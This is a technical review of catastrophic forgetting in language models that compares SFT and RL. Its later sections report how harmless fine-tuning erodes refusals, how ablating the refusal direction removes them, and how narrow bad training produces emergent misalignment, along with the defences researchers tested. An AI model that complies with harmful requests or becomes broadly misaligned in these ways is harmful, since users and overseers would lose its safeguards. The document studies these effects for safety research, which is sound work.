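The assumption that matters most for language models is that the starting model has no style preferences, but a pretrained model has many. RL updates each right word in proportion to its probability, so if the model already produces "yes" more often than "yep", that preference grows. These style updates contain the factor $1-P$, so they fade as the model learns to give the right meaning. SFT, by contrast, keeps changing the style of a model that is always right until its style matches the teacher's.

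Sampling also weakens the result. If RL samples one answer and rewards it, the style update is the same as if a teacher had written that answer. If the model has no initial style preference, these updates average to zero, but each one leaves the model with a slight preference, which later updates can strengthen.

In simulations with eight tasks and six styles per meaning, RL made errors when each task had only 25 prompts, but it made fewer than SFT at every learning rate. When Liang and colleagues used average updates and gave the teacher no style preference, the gap between SFT and RL disappeared. It also disappeared when they set the mean of every task's prompts to zero. A developer could test the result about style preference on a language model by rewriting the examples in the model's own style before SFT.

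### A bound on the overlap between two tasks' gradients

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, study the inner product of two tasks' gradients without assuming any particular network. Write $S_k = \nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x)$ for the direction that makes response $y_k$ more likely. GRPO samples $G$ responses to a prompt, and its gradient, ignoring clipping, is

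$$g = \frac1G\sum_{k=1}^G \hat A_k\,S_k = \frac1G\sum_{k=1}^G \hat A_k\,(S_k-\bar S),$$

where $\bar S$ is the average of the group's $S_k$. The two expressions are equal because the advantages in a group add up to zero. Any direction that all the responses share therefore drops out.

Suppose four responses have $S_k$ equal to (10, 1), (10, −1), (10, 0) and (10, 0), and only the first is correct. Its advantage is 1.73, and each of the others has an advantage of −0.58. The advantages sum to zero, so the shared first coordinate cancels, leaving a gradient of (0, 0.58). If another task's responses also all have a first coordinate of 10, that coordinate adds nothing to the dot product of the two RL gradients. It would add 100 if the gradients were plain averages of each group's $S_k$.

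From this, Zhu and colleagues derive two bounds on the expected inner product between tasks $i$ and $j$:

$$|\text{SFT overlap}| \le M_i M_j, \qquad |\text{RL overlap}| \le V_i V_j.$$

$M_i$ bounds the typical length of the gradient on a teacher's response, and $V_i$ bounds the typical distance of the gradients on the model's own responses from their group average. Both bounds on the overlap hold because an inner product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths. They limit the size of the overlap but don't determine whether it is helpful or harmful.

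The theorem also does not imply that $V$ is smaller than $M$. In measurements on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the gradient had a length of about 7 on teachers' responses and 0.1 on the model's own, with a spread of about 0.01 within a group.

This may be due less to the advantages than to the source of the responses. If responses are sampled from the model's own distribution, their $S_k$ average to zero because probabilities sum to one. In a large group, $\bar S$ is therefore close to zero, and the advantages have little to cancel. The shared part in these measurements may have come from the sampling settings, which favoured likely tokens and excluded the least likely ones. But even without any cancellation, RL's gradients would have been about seventy times shorter than SFT's.

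### Why gradients that point the same way can still do harm

Zhu and colleagues found a cosine similarity of about 0.1 between different tasks' SFT gradients and 0.001 between their RL gradients. They interpret the larger value as a source of conflict, and also argue that the cosine for SFT has a positive lower bound. But to first order, if two tasks' gradients have a positive inner product, a gradient descent step on one task should also reduce the other's loss.

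As in the earlier curvature example, gradients can agree at the start of training and conflict later. Suppose a model has one weight $w$, which starts at 0, and two tasks with losses $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$ and $\tfrac12(w-3)^2$. Both gradients initially push $w$ upwards, so their cosine is 1. Training on the first task moves $w$ to 1 and reduces that task's loss from 0.5 to 0. Training on the second task then moves $w$ to 3, which raises the first task's loss to 2, four times its value before any training.

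Both losses can also fall while the abilities they are meant to measure get worse. SFT losses measure how well the model imitates a teacher's text, and teachers for different tasks may share a format or a habit of reasoning at length. Learning that shared style lowers both losses but doesn't necessarily preserve the model's earlier accuracy.

A new update can damage the old behaviour even when it is perpendicular to the old update. Suppose the old task's loss is half the squared distance of two weights from their optimal values, and the second weight was already optimal, so training changed only the first. If a new task then moves the second weight by 1, its update is perpendicular to the old one but raises the old loss by 0.5. Interference depends on which weights the old behaviour relies on, including those the old training didn't move.

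Zhu and colleagues report a cosine of about $10^{-5}$ between the total weight changes of different RL runs. Two random directions in 1.5 billion dimensions have a typical cosine of $1/\sqrt{1.5\times10^9}$, or $2.6\times10^{-5}$. The RL updates therefore look unrelated, with no sign that training steers them away from each other. SFT updates had cosines with magnitudes of 0.1 to 1, and some pairs, such as mathematics and code, had negative cosines.

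### Training on four tasks in turn

The same researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on mathematics, science, code and logic puzzles, either one after another in that order or all mixed together. The accuracies at the end were, in per cent:

| | Mathematics | Science | Code | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 83.1 | 34.9 | 15.0 | 31.0 |
| SFT, in turn | 78.2 | 31.1 | 14.3 | 9.0 |
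| SFT, mixed | 84.6 | 38.9 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
| RL, in turn | 86.6 | 49.3 | 17.3 | 43.0 |
| RL, mixed | 85.2 | 43.2 | 15.7 | 37.0 |

SFT in turn left the model worse than it started on every task, whereas RL in turn was the best method on all four.

However, the largest drop under SFT can't come from forgetting the logic training, because logic was trained last. SFT on logic alone raised accuracy to 35.0%, while SFT on science alone lowered it to 10.0%. When logic training followed the other stages, it evidently failed to repair the damage. Training all the weights led to the same problem, with a final accuracy of 11% for this model and 46% for a 7-billion-parameter model that had started at 62%. Either the earlier stages made logic much harder to learn, or something else went wrong in the last stage. The proposed theory explains neither possibility, because it concerns damage to tasks learned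 earlier.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the training method, because SFT and RL used different datasets for mathematics and code, and SFT's learning rate was about three times as high. The higher learning rate could contribute to forgetting, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since the weight changes differed by a factor of more than 200.

In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues tested whether separate updates are compatible. They trained a copy of the model on each of four tasks and added all four weight changes to the starting model. The merged RL models kept about 95% of the single-task scores, and the merged SFT models about 66%. These percentages understate the interference because the starting model already achieved most of those scores. With RL, merging reduced the average gain over the starting model from 9.3 points to 6.6 at the smaller model size and from 6.5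 to 3.3 at the larger. So even RL updates interfered enough to lose up to about half of the gain from training.

RL tasks can also interfere with each other more severely. When the researchers merged a model trained by RL on logic games such as Sudoku with the mathematics model, performance fell by 4% on mathematics and 6% on the games. They acknowledge that some pairs of tasks are unsuitable for merging.

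### How large the updates are

Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, measured the total change in the weights of Llama-3.1-8B under three methods. (A different Ren wrote the work on learning dynamics.) One method is SFT on the model's own correct responses, much like Self-SFT.

| Length of the weight change | Mathematics | Code | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
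| SFT | 6.50 | 7.75 | 4.83 |
| SFT on the model's own responses | 2.36 | 2.17 | 1.70 |
| RL (GRPO) | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

Changing the source of the responses reduced the update to about a third of its size, and switching from SFT to RL reduced it to about a third again. However, Shenfeld and colleagues found that the size of an update is only a rough guide to forgetting.

Ren and colleagues attribute the remaining gap between RL and SFT to shrinking advantages. For a given prompt, the average size of the advantage can't exceed the standard deviation of the rewards. As the model improves, nearly all its responses earn the same reward, so the advantages approach zero and RL stops changing the weights. They argue that SFT keeps changing them as strongly as before.

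This argument works better for plain RL than for GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, and it also underrates how much SFT slows down. Consider a model in which a single logit controls the probability $p$ of a right answer. The average push on that logit is $1-p$ for SFT on right answers, $p(1-p)$ for RL without the division and $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for GRPO:

| Success rate | SFT | RL without division | GRPO |
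|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 0.0099 | 0.0995 |

All three fade, but GRPO fades most slowly. Its updates become rarer more than they become smaller. At a 99% success rate, 85% of 16-response groups are entirely correct and cause no update, while dividing by the standard deviation keeps the other groups' advantages at full size.

The claim about SFT is still partly right. A teacher can usually word a response in many ways, so the model can't make every training response nearly certain. The average gradient is zero at the minimum of the loss, but individual batches keep moving the weights.

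In a test on merged models, Ren and colleagues found that the damage to an SFT model depends on the direction of a weight change as well as its size. Moving the model's weights in a random direction did little damage, but moving them equally far towards a merge with a model trained on another task noticeably reduced performance. RL models withstood both kinds of change. However, RL models trained on different tasks lie close together, so their step towards the merge was much shorter. The test therefore doesn't show that RL changes weights in safer directions.

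Models trained with GRPO lost more performance when merged if the updates on wrong answers were removed and everything else was kept. This fits the cancellation argument, since the remaining advantages no longer add up to zero. It fits less well with the chemistry experiment in *RL's Razor*, where learning from correct answers alone caused about as much forgetting as GRPO. Updates on wrong answers may affect merging and sequential training differently.

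### Whether half the weights really conflict

SFT and RL may also change the same weights in opposite directions. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple before Integration*, trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each method on the same data and compared the weight changes. In most layers, the SFT change had a length of 15 to 20 and the RL change a length below 1. The two changes had opposite signs on 44.91% of the weights, which the paper describes as severe interference.

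Two unrelated sets of random changes would have opposite signs on 50% of the weights, so a share of 44.91% is slightly less conflict than chance. If the two sets of changes are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, the expected share is $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$, and 44.91% corresponds to a correlation of about +0.16. But there may be no correlation, because weights that didn't change can't have opposite signs. If RL left a tenth of the weights unchanged and the remaining signs were random, the share would be 45%.

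Yuan and colleagues report that the conflict ratio between the SFT and RL objectives stayed close to 0.5 throughout joint training, and take this as evidence of persistent conflict. But unrelated gradients would also give a ratio of about 0.5, whether the ratio counts weights whose gradients have opposite signs or batches where the inner product is negative. Counting signs also ignores how large the gradients are. The gradients (10, 1, 1) and (10, −1, −1) disagree on two weights out of three, yet their inner product is 98, so a step on one objective would strongly help the other.

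To reduce the conflict, the researchers kept only the largest tenth of each set of changes. The share of kept RL changes that coincided with an SFT change of the opposite sign then fell from 48.33% to 7.1%. Most of that drop is expected simply from keeping fewer changes. If the two selections were independent, a tenth of the kept RL changes would coincide with a kept SFT change, and half of those would have opposite signs, giving 5%.

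SFT and RL made their largest changes in somewhat different parts of the network. Among the weights that rescale activations between layers (LayerNorm), 19.9% were in the largest tenth of SFT's changes and 14.6% were in the largest tenth of RL's. In the final layer, which produces the logits, the shares were 0.5% for SFT and 4.4% for RL. The pattern was similar in Llama 3.1 8B. Both copies learned from the same data, so these measurements compare two training methods, not an old task with a new one.

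### Whether RL updates are sparse

If RL changed only a small share of the weights, tasks could avoid interfering with each other by changing different weights. Zhu and colleagues use this idea to help explain their results. They found that RL moved about 20% of the weights by more than $10^{-5}$, compared with 93% for SFT.

Counting the weights that changed by more than a fixed threshold can't distinguish sparse updates from small ones. If SFT's changes followed a bell curve, making them all 15 times smaller would reduce the share of weights above the threshold from 93% to 20%, even though every weight would still have changed. This model was also fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small added matrices whose product usually changes nearly every weight they are attached to.

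Shenfeld and colleagues ruled out sparse weight updates as the reason their RL runs forgot less, and traced the sparsity to bfloat16 rounding. How many weights this rounding leaves unchanged depends on the learning rate. Zhu and colleagues used a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$ for RL, at which the AdamW optimiser typically moves a weight by about $3\times10^{-6}$ in one step. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so a step this small would be rounded away if added directly to a 16-bit weight of 0.02. Only weights smaller than about 0.001 would change. At $10^{-5}$, their learning rate for SFT, weights up to about 0.004 would change, so a higher learning rate alone makes an update look less sparse.

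Many training systems keep a 32-bit copy of the weights, which lets small steps add up. Even then, a weight can look unchanged in the saved 16-bit model if it moved too little overall.

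## Whether lost behaviour is erased or no longer selected

A model that fails at an old task after fine-tuning may have lost the ability, or it may still have the ability and now give some other kind of response. Roughly,

$$P(\text{right answer}) = P(\text{old kind of response}) \times P(\text{right} \mid \text{old kind of response}).$$

Suppose a model used to attempt a task every time and get it right 90% of the time, and its accuracy has fallen to 9%. It may be attempting the task one time in ten, as skilfully as before, or attempting it every time and usually failing. A benchmark score can't distinguish these cases, but a small correction is enough to fix the first, while the second requires the model to learn the task again. In the two-mode model, the first case is mass forgetting and the second is drift of the old component, though both can happen at once in a real network.

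If a reworded prompt brings an ability back, the weights must still hold it, but they may hold it even if no prompt works. Brief retraining can reveal abilities that prompts miss, as long as the retraining examples don't teach the missing answers. Researchers can also examine the network's internal activity, ideally by removing a suspected cause of the loss and checking whether the old behaviour returns.

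In 2023, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan used the prompt test to recover abilities that fine-tuned models seemed to have lost. According to Harmon and colleagues' summary of that work, fine-tuning skews the model's inference about which task a prompt calls for but leaves its capabilities in place.

### Retraining without teaching the answers

In a retraining test, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025, *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*) trained a new language model on invented biographies of 100,000 people and to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%, and it later rose only to about 20%.

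At many points during fine-tuning, Zheng and colleagues retrained a copy of the model on questions about half of the people it had learned about earlier, then tested it on the other half. The copies scored nearly 100% after 150 steps and 96% at the end, whereas a copy that had lost the facts about the second half would have scored close to zero. Almost all of the fall in accuracy was therefore recoverable, which is why they call it spurious forgetting. But the test required tens of thousands of old examples, so it doesn't show that a user could have reached the facts by rewording a question.

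During the first 150 steps, the gradients of the old and new tasks pointed in opposite directions, and the updates mostly undid what the model had learned about answering questions. Freezing the lower layers raised final accuracy on the old task from 11% to 44%, while other methods that stored no old data reached at most 22%.

### How new facts can hide old ones

Palit, Draye and colleagues explain how this can happen in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026). They trained a Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on two sets of invented people. The answers for set A, such as cities and employers, came from one half of a list, and those for set B from the other. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from B's half. Recall of A collapsed, then partly recovered, although A never reappeared in training. After that it slowly declined.

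They reproduced this pattern in a two-layer network. It looks up each fact using a vector called a key,

$$k_i = \sqrt{c}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-c}\,e_i,$$

where $\mu$ is common to all facts, $e_i$ is specific to one fact, and $c$ sets how much the keys share. The specific parts are nearly perpendicular, so any two keys have an inner product of about $c$. When the new facts all push towards the same half of the list, the internal state $h$ of every old fact therefore moves in nearly the same way,

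$$\frac{dh_{\text{old}}}{dt} \approx -c\;\bar\delta_{\text{new}},$$

where $\bar\delta_{\text{new}}$ is the average gradient of the new loss with respect to the new facts' internal states. This common shift favours every answer in B's half, but it barely changes the differences between the old facts.

The logits below illustrate how a shift of this kind differs from the loss of an individual fact:

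| State of an old fact from A | Right answer | Best wrong answer in A's half | Best answer in B's half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Hidden by a common shift | 10 | 6 | 12 |
| Eroded | 5 | 6 | 3 |

The model's answers in the last two rows are wrong. Subtracting 9 from every answer in B's half would fix the hidden fact, but no single correction applied to all facts would reliably fix the eroded one.

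The recovery depends on a normalisation layer, which rescales each internal state to a fixed length. Because the length is fixed, a larger common part makes the part specific to each fact smaller. This helps early in training, when the specific parts of the new facts still point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the new facts, a large common part weakens the specific parts that now give the right answers, so training shrinks it and the model can recall the old facts again. Without normalisation, the two-layer network never recovered the old facts.

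Palit and colleagues tested the explanation in the Transformer by averaging the change in logits over all the A facts about the same attribute and subtracting that average. The collapse disappeared, leaving only the slow decline. The collapse was deeper at higher learning rates, so some of the forgetting that high rates cause in other experiments may be reversible too.

A pretrained model, OLMo 2 with one billion parameters, showed a similar collapse in accuracy on real facts it could recall before fine-tuning. The old facts partly came back when the new facts were about invented people with random employers and cities, but never when they were about real products and their makers. The researchers suggest that the kind of product helps predict the kind of maker, so the common shift stays useful and training doesn't undo it, though the two sets of facts also differ in other ways. Removing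 the largest direction from each weight matrix's update restored most of the lost facts in both cases, whereas removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also removed some of the new facts, but at equal accuracy on new facts, the edited model recalled more old facts than the unedited model.

### Cases of real loss

The slow decline in these experiments is real loss. When the new answers came from both halves of the list, recall of A and B fell slowly and steadily, without a sudden collapse that could be reversed. In the two-layer network, removing the common shift barely helped the B facts, whose answers the new facts reused. Old knowledge can also be lost when the network is full, as in the small models that Marek and colleagues pretrained close to capacity.

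*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* looks for damage in circuits, groups of components that work together on a task. In Qwen 2.5 3B, SFT on science questions disrupted the circuits behind old abilities more than RL did. But a disrupted circuit may be repairable, or other components may be able to perform its function, so this measure needs to be paired with a recovery test.

### What happens to refusals

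Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) confirmed this in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, where they trained models on code, German news summaries and science questions in all six possible orders. Llama 3 8B complied with 5.8% of 240 harmful requests before training and 33.5% on average afterwards. Mistral 7B went from 52.1% to 68.7%.

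Llama's final rate ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% depending on the order of the tasks. Science questions raised the rate to only 10.4% when they came first, but the final rate averaged 47.7% when they came last. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports weaker safety in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B after training on school mathematics, though the drop was smaller than after training on harmful data.

A model that has stopped refusing may no longer recognise harmful requests, or it may recognise them and answer anyway. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also measured how often the models refused harmless requests that merely look harmful, and comparing the two refusal rates helps to separate these explanations. If training simply made a model more willing to answer everything, the log-odds of refusing, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, would fall by about the same amount for both kinds of request, and the gap between them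 would stay the same. Averages over three task orders give:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless lookalikes refused | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97% → 64% | 72% → 11% | 2.5 → 2.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 72% → 15% | 13% → 4% | 2.8 → 1.5 |

Llama's figures are consistent with a general shift towards answering that left its ability to tell the requests apart intact. Mistral's gap shrank by about half, which suggests some damage to that ability. The comparison is rough because the first column is based on only 60 prompts.

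The internal measurements support the same conclusion. In many models, refusals depend heavily on one direction in the network's activations, which researchers find by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. Removing this direction from Llama eliminated 69% of its refusals before fine-tuning and 65% afterwards, so largely the same mechanism was probably still producing them. In Mistral, removing it eliminated 42% of refusals before fine-tuning but slightly increased them afterwards.

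### Why restored refusals are weak evidence

Zheng and colleagues also applied the retraining test to refusals. After brief fine-tuning known to undermine safety, Llama 2 7B's safety score fell from 100% to 0%. Training on ten refusals written by the original model brought the score back to about 99%.

Such a quick recovery suggests that the model had kept its earlier safety training, but refusing is also easy to learn from scratch. The test contains only harmful requests, so a model that refused every request would also get a perfect score. A stronger test would give the same ten examples to a model with no safety training and check that both models still answered harmless questions.

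Quick recoveries can also have superficial causes. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes broadly misaligned models that seemed to recover after only a few good examples. Most of the effect came from differences in response length between the datasets. With lengths equalised, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

Even a behaviour that survives fine-tuning may rely on a new mechanism. In one condition, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added 500 safety examples to each task's 5,000 training examples. Llama then complied with 1.2% of harmful requests, but removing its refusal direction eliminated only 6% of its refusals. Another direction or layer may have been producing the rest. So if refusals return after retraining, the old mechanism has not necessarily returned.

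### Losses that an average hides

In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety training fades equally for everyone it is meant to protect. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on one of three safety tasks and then on one of three question-answering tasks, and also did this in the reverse order. Each dataset had 2,261 examples.

The model usually forgot the safety tasks more than the others. Training on school science lowered accuracy on questions about social bias by 43 points, whereas training on the bias questions lowered accuracy on school science by only 1 point. But scores on a third safety task, responding well to criticism, fell by less than 5 points in every combination, so safety content alone doesn't make a behaviour fragile. The sharpness of the loss surface is a better explanation. Training on the tasks that the model later forgot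 most had ended at sharper minima, and sharpness accounted for 85% of the variation in average forgetting across the six tasks.

The losses were most uneven in a task on recognising toxic statements about 13 groups, and a developer who monitored only average accuracy would have missed the unevenness. After training on yes-or-no common-sense questions, average accuracy fell by 38 points, and accuracy on statements about Muslims fell by about 10 points more. Accuracy on these statements also fell the most after each of the other two question-answering tasks.

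Uneven loss across groups could come from a single shift towards the answer "not toxic", which would do the most harm where the model had been least certain, so it doesn't necessarily mean that training erased some groups' protections and only hid others'. Accuracy after the common-sense training was 53%, close to chance on a two-way question, which could mean that the model was giving nearly the same answer every time. Ung and colleagues found that retraining on 5% of the safety data nearly restored the original accuracy, which also suggests that much of the knowledge remained.

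### Whether safety erosion is ordinary forgetting

If refusals are learned behaviours like any other, methods designed to prevent forgetting should protect them. Alssum and colleagues tested this on a Llama 2 7B model that they had trained for safety themselves. The percentages of harmful prompts that drew an unsafe response after further training on harmless data were:

| Method | Mathematics | Film reviews | Code |
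|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 66.0 | 6.2 | 46.4 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8 | 1.6 | 8.7 |
| Gradient projection (A-GEM) | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Matching stored outputs (DER) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

DER's success is weak evidence about the cause of the erosion, because DER keeps training the model on safety prompts, which would help whatever the cause. A-GEM, a version of gradient episodic memory that needs less computation, is more informative because it never trains the model to refuse and only removes the conflicting part of each update. It almost eliminated the damage, which is strong evidence that gradient interference was the cause, at least in this model.

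One objection is that refusals are unusually shallow. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado describe later work by Qi and colleagues that traced the fragility of safety training to its concentration in the first few tokens of a response. If so, a small change to how responses begin could remove a refusal. This would explain why refusals are easy to lose, but interference could still cause the change in those tokens.

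Projection protected refusals less well when the new data contradicted them. When a tenth of the mathematics data was harmful, the unsafe rate rose to 16.6% with the projection method A-GEM, but only to 2.3% with DER.

Preserving a model's original behaviour may not be enough to make it safe. The original Mistral model complied with about half of the harmful requests, and when Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained it to match its original outputs on the safety examples, it complied with 46.7%. Training on refusals from another source cut this to 1.0%, but the model then refused 66% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, up from 13%. In the two-mode model, the refusals used for training come from a third distribution, and they taught Mistral a stricter behaviour than it had before.

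### Keeping a narrow change narrow

Fine-tuning can also add bad behaviour. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad answers, such as code with hidden security flaws, begins to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats this as related to weakened refusals but distinct from them. Forgetting may contribute, but it doesn't by itself explain why the model starts giving a new kind of answer.

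One way to contain the change is to apply the KL penalty that Marek and colleagues used on replayed text to unrelated prompts:

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \kappa\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{unrelated}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

$\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. Mixing the starting model's own answers to general questions into the training data applies a sampled version of this penalty, because SFT on those answers minimises the same KL divergence.

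Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested that mixture on Qwen 2.5 7B, with the extra answers amounting to 5% of the data. They also tested a KL penalty on the narrow training prompts themselves. The percentages of misaligned responses to general questions (broad) and to questions from the training domain (narrow) were:

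| Bad training data | No defence, broad | No defence, narrow | KL on training prompts, broad | KL on training prompts, narrow | Own answers mixed in, broad | Own answers mixed in, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 51.6 | 0.4 | 25.7 | 0.7 | 54.1 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 22.7 | 2.2 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 22.5 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 51.7 | 1.6 | 35.8 | 4.9 | 52.2 |
| Security | 26.3 | 16.8 | 2.0 | 6.6 | 0.6 | 17.7 |

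Adding a KL penalty on training prompts and mixing in the starting model's own answers to general questions both greatly reduced the broad change. Mixing in those answers left the narrow behaviour almost unchanged, but the penalty suppressed much of it. The penalty can also block harmless learning. In a test where arithmetic symbols swapped meanings, ordinary SFT reached 30% to 38% accuracy and the penalised model reached at most 1%. Each figure comes from a single run, and a judge model decided which answers counted as misaligned.

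The network could therefore learn the narrow behaviour without learning most of the broad one. Training on narrow data alone changed both because no examples in the data counteracted the broader change, and the network uses the same weights for other prompts. This agrees with Störk's result that forgetting is avoidable in principle when two tasks don't require different outputs for the same input.

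The narrow solution may be unstable, however. According to Kaczér and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that general misalignment is more stable than narrow misalignment and needs smaller weight changes. A KL penalty suppressed the general version, but the misalignment became general again after a little more training without the penalty.

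## Which assumptions of the mixture model hold for language models

The theorems about the two-mode model are correct given their assumptions. Six of those assumptions determine whether the theorems explain forgetting in language models, and language models meet some of the six much better than others.

### Old and new answers compete for one prompt

The mixture model has no prompts, so old and new responses share a single distribution. Because its probabilities sum to one, the old behaviour loses whatever probability the new one gains. This is the only cause of mass forgetting in the model. A language model has a separate distribution for every prompt, and most old behaviours are responses to prompts that do not appear in the new data.

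Some behaviours do compete. For example, a model can answer a mathematics question directly or reason first, and it can reply in English or in Spanish. For the SFT loss, Störk measures this rivalry as the unavoidable part of forgetting, which is a weighted Jensen–Shannon divergence between the responses that the two tasks require for the same input. It is zero for an input that only one task uses, and $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ if both tasks use the input equally often and require completely different responses. In Störk's experiment on four domains of text, rivalry explained at most 3% of the forgetting.

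Rivalry is not the only mechanism, because training on multiple-choice questions can also make a model worse at open-ended chat. Chen and colleagues found that after SFT on MMLU, Llama 8B's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 41.6% to 11.6%, and Qwen 7B's from 36.5% to 19.9%. After GRPO, the rates were 41.2% and 36.0%. Shenfeld and colleagues likewise found that a network got worse at classifying clothes when they trained it only on digits.

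A small change adds prompts to the mixture model. Let the logit of the old weight be $\phi(x) = v\cdot h(x)$, where $h(x)$ is a frozen vector of features for prompt $x$ and training changes $v$. Suppose all new prompts share one feature vector of length 1. Whenever training lowers the logit on new prompts, it lowers the logit on an old prompt by $k$ times as much, where $k$ is the inner product of the two feature vectors. If SFT drives the old weight on new prompts from 0.75 to 0.01, an old prompt that starts with an old weight of 0.99 ends up as follows:

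| Similarity of the prompts, $k$ | Old weight on the old prompt |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.25 |

In this version, forgetting depends on how similar the prompts are, a factor the original model leaves out. This version is also closer to the work that inspired Chen and colleagues, in which Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed that a fine-tuned model infers the wrong task from its prompt.

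One result from Joshi and colleagues fits this picture. Most of the drop in their runs came from tests in which the model writes a response, such as coding, mathematics and refusing harmful requests. Scores on tests with fixed answer options stayed comparatively stable. Fixed options prevent a model from switching to another kind of response, so a shift in mixture weight would do little harm there. But small errors could also explain the difference, because they have more chances to ruin a long response. If each token has a 1% chance of ruining the answer, only 37% of 100-token responses would be unaffected. Testing the same ability in both formats, as Joshi and colleagues suggest, would help to separate lost knowledge from knowledge the model no longer expresses.

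### Each behaviour has its own parameters

The old component stays in place because it has its own parameters. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that if the modes also don't overlap, the gradient on a correct old component is exactly zero under either direction of KL to the mixture. Overlap adds only a small gradient, which shrinks exponentially as the modes get further apart.

The mixture model predicts that fine-tuning a language model will do almost no damage to behaviours unlike the new one. But at the high learning rate, Piskorz and colleagues found drops of more than 11 points on unrelated benchmarks, even in students trained with reverse KL on their own text.

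Language models do have some weights that belong to a single token. Each token has an output embedding, a vector used to compute its logit. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces much of the forgetting to the output embeddings of tokens that never appear in the new data. The experiments mostly trained models on Korean text. Freezing the output embeddings with the smallest gradients removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five settings, without impairing learning. Freezing the corresponding input embeddings made almost no difference.

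So having their own weights did not protect these tokens, probably because of the optimiser. SFT slightly lowers the logit of every token other than the target, and AdamW's rescaling magnifies these small gradients. Only a constant added to the divisor, usually $10^{-8}$, limits this magnification. A steady gradient of $10^{-7}$ therefore moves a weight 91% as far as one of $10^{-3}$. With a constant of $10^{-5}$, it would move the weight only 1% as far. Raising the constant for output embeddings removed up to 74% of the forgetting where forgetting was mild. It removed only 10% in a more severe case, and in the worst case it increased forgetting by 22%.

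Under AdamW, a tiny but steady gradient can move a parameter almost as fast as a large one. This weakens the theorem on drift, which bounds the gradient on the old component but not the component's movement. Noise reduces the effect because it raises AdamW's running average of the squared gradient, which makes each step smaller. If the noise is a hundred times larger than the steady part of the gradient, the parameter moves on average about 1% as far per step as it would without noise.

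### The RL target contains the old behaviour

In the mixture model, reverse KL preserves the old mode because its target includes that mode. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan include it by using a specially designed reward, which an ordinary verifier doesn't provide. In their study of style, Liang and colleagues, who include Balasubramanian, acknowledge that the earlier comparison of forward and reverse KL depends on the targets as well as the objectives.

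GRPO without a KL penalty is a strong test of this assumption, because no explicit target then holds the old mode. Suppose new responses earn 1, old ones earn 0 and the modes don't overlap. At equal learning rates, the mixture model predicts the following:

| Training method | Rate of change of the old weight's logit | Time for the old weight to fall from 0.75 to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on new data | $-\beta$ | 12 |
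| RL on the average reward | $-\beta(1-\beta)$ | 18 |
| GRPO | $-\sqrt{\beta(1-\beta)}$ | 8 |

GRPO without a penalty should therefore lose the old mode faster than SFT does. But in experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Shenfeld and colleagues, it caused far less forgetting than SFT.

These results are strong evidence that something other than an explicit target protected old behaviour in those runs. They don't contradict the theorem, since the reward applied only to training prompts and most of the old behaviours were responses to other prompts. A target may matter more in longer training, since Lai and colleagues got worse results on a sequence of seven tasks without the penalty.

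Cheng and colleagues propose an explanation that doesn't require the target to contain the old mode. In their theoretical model, each response follows a strategy. RL strengthens every strategy that works on the training task, whereas SFT keeps only the strategies with the most support in the demonstrations. An old strategy therefore survives RL if it also solves the new task. This could explain why a model keeps several ways of doing mathematics, but it explains little about abilities that the new task doesn't use.

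### The new behaviour is already within reach

The main simulation starts with a spare component close enough to the new target for on-policy training to find it. Chen and colleagues justify this by saying that practical language models arguably have many modes, but they don't measure how close any mode is to a new task.

Many tasks probably meet the assumption. If a model solves 0.1% of problems, one pass through 10,000 prompts with five responses each produces about 50 correct answers to reinforce. Cheng and colleagues' results on BoxNet show that RL can make progress on a task the starting model rarely solves. Invented facts are different, because a model has almost no chance of guessing an imaginary author's birthplace and employer.

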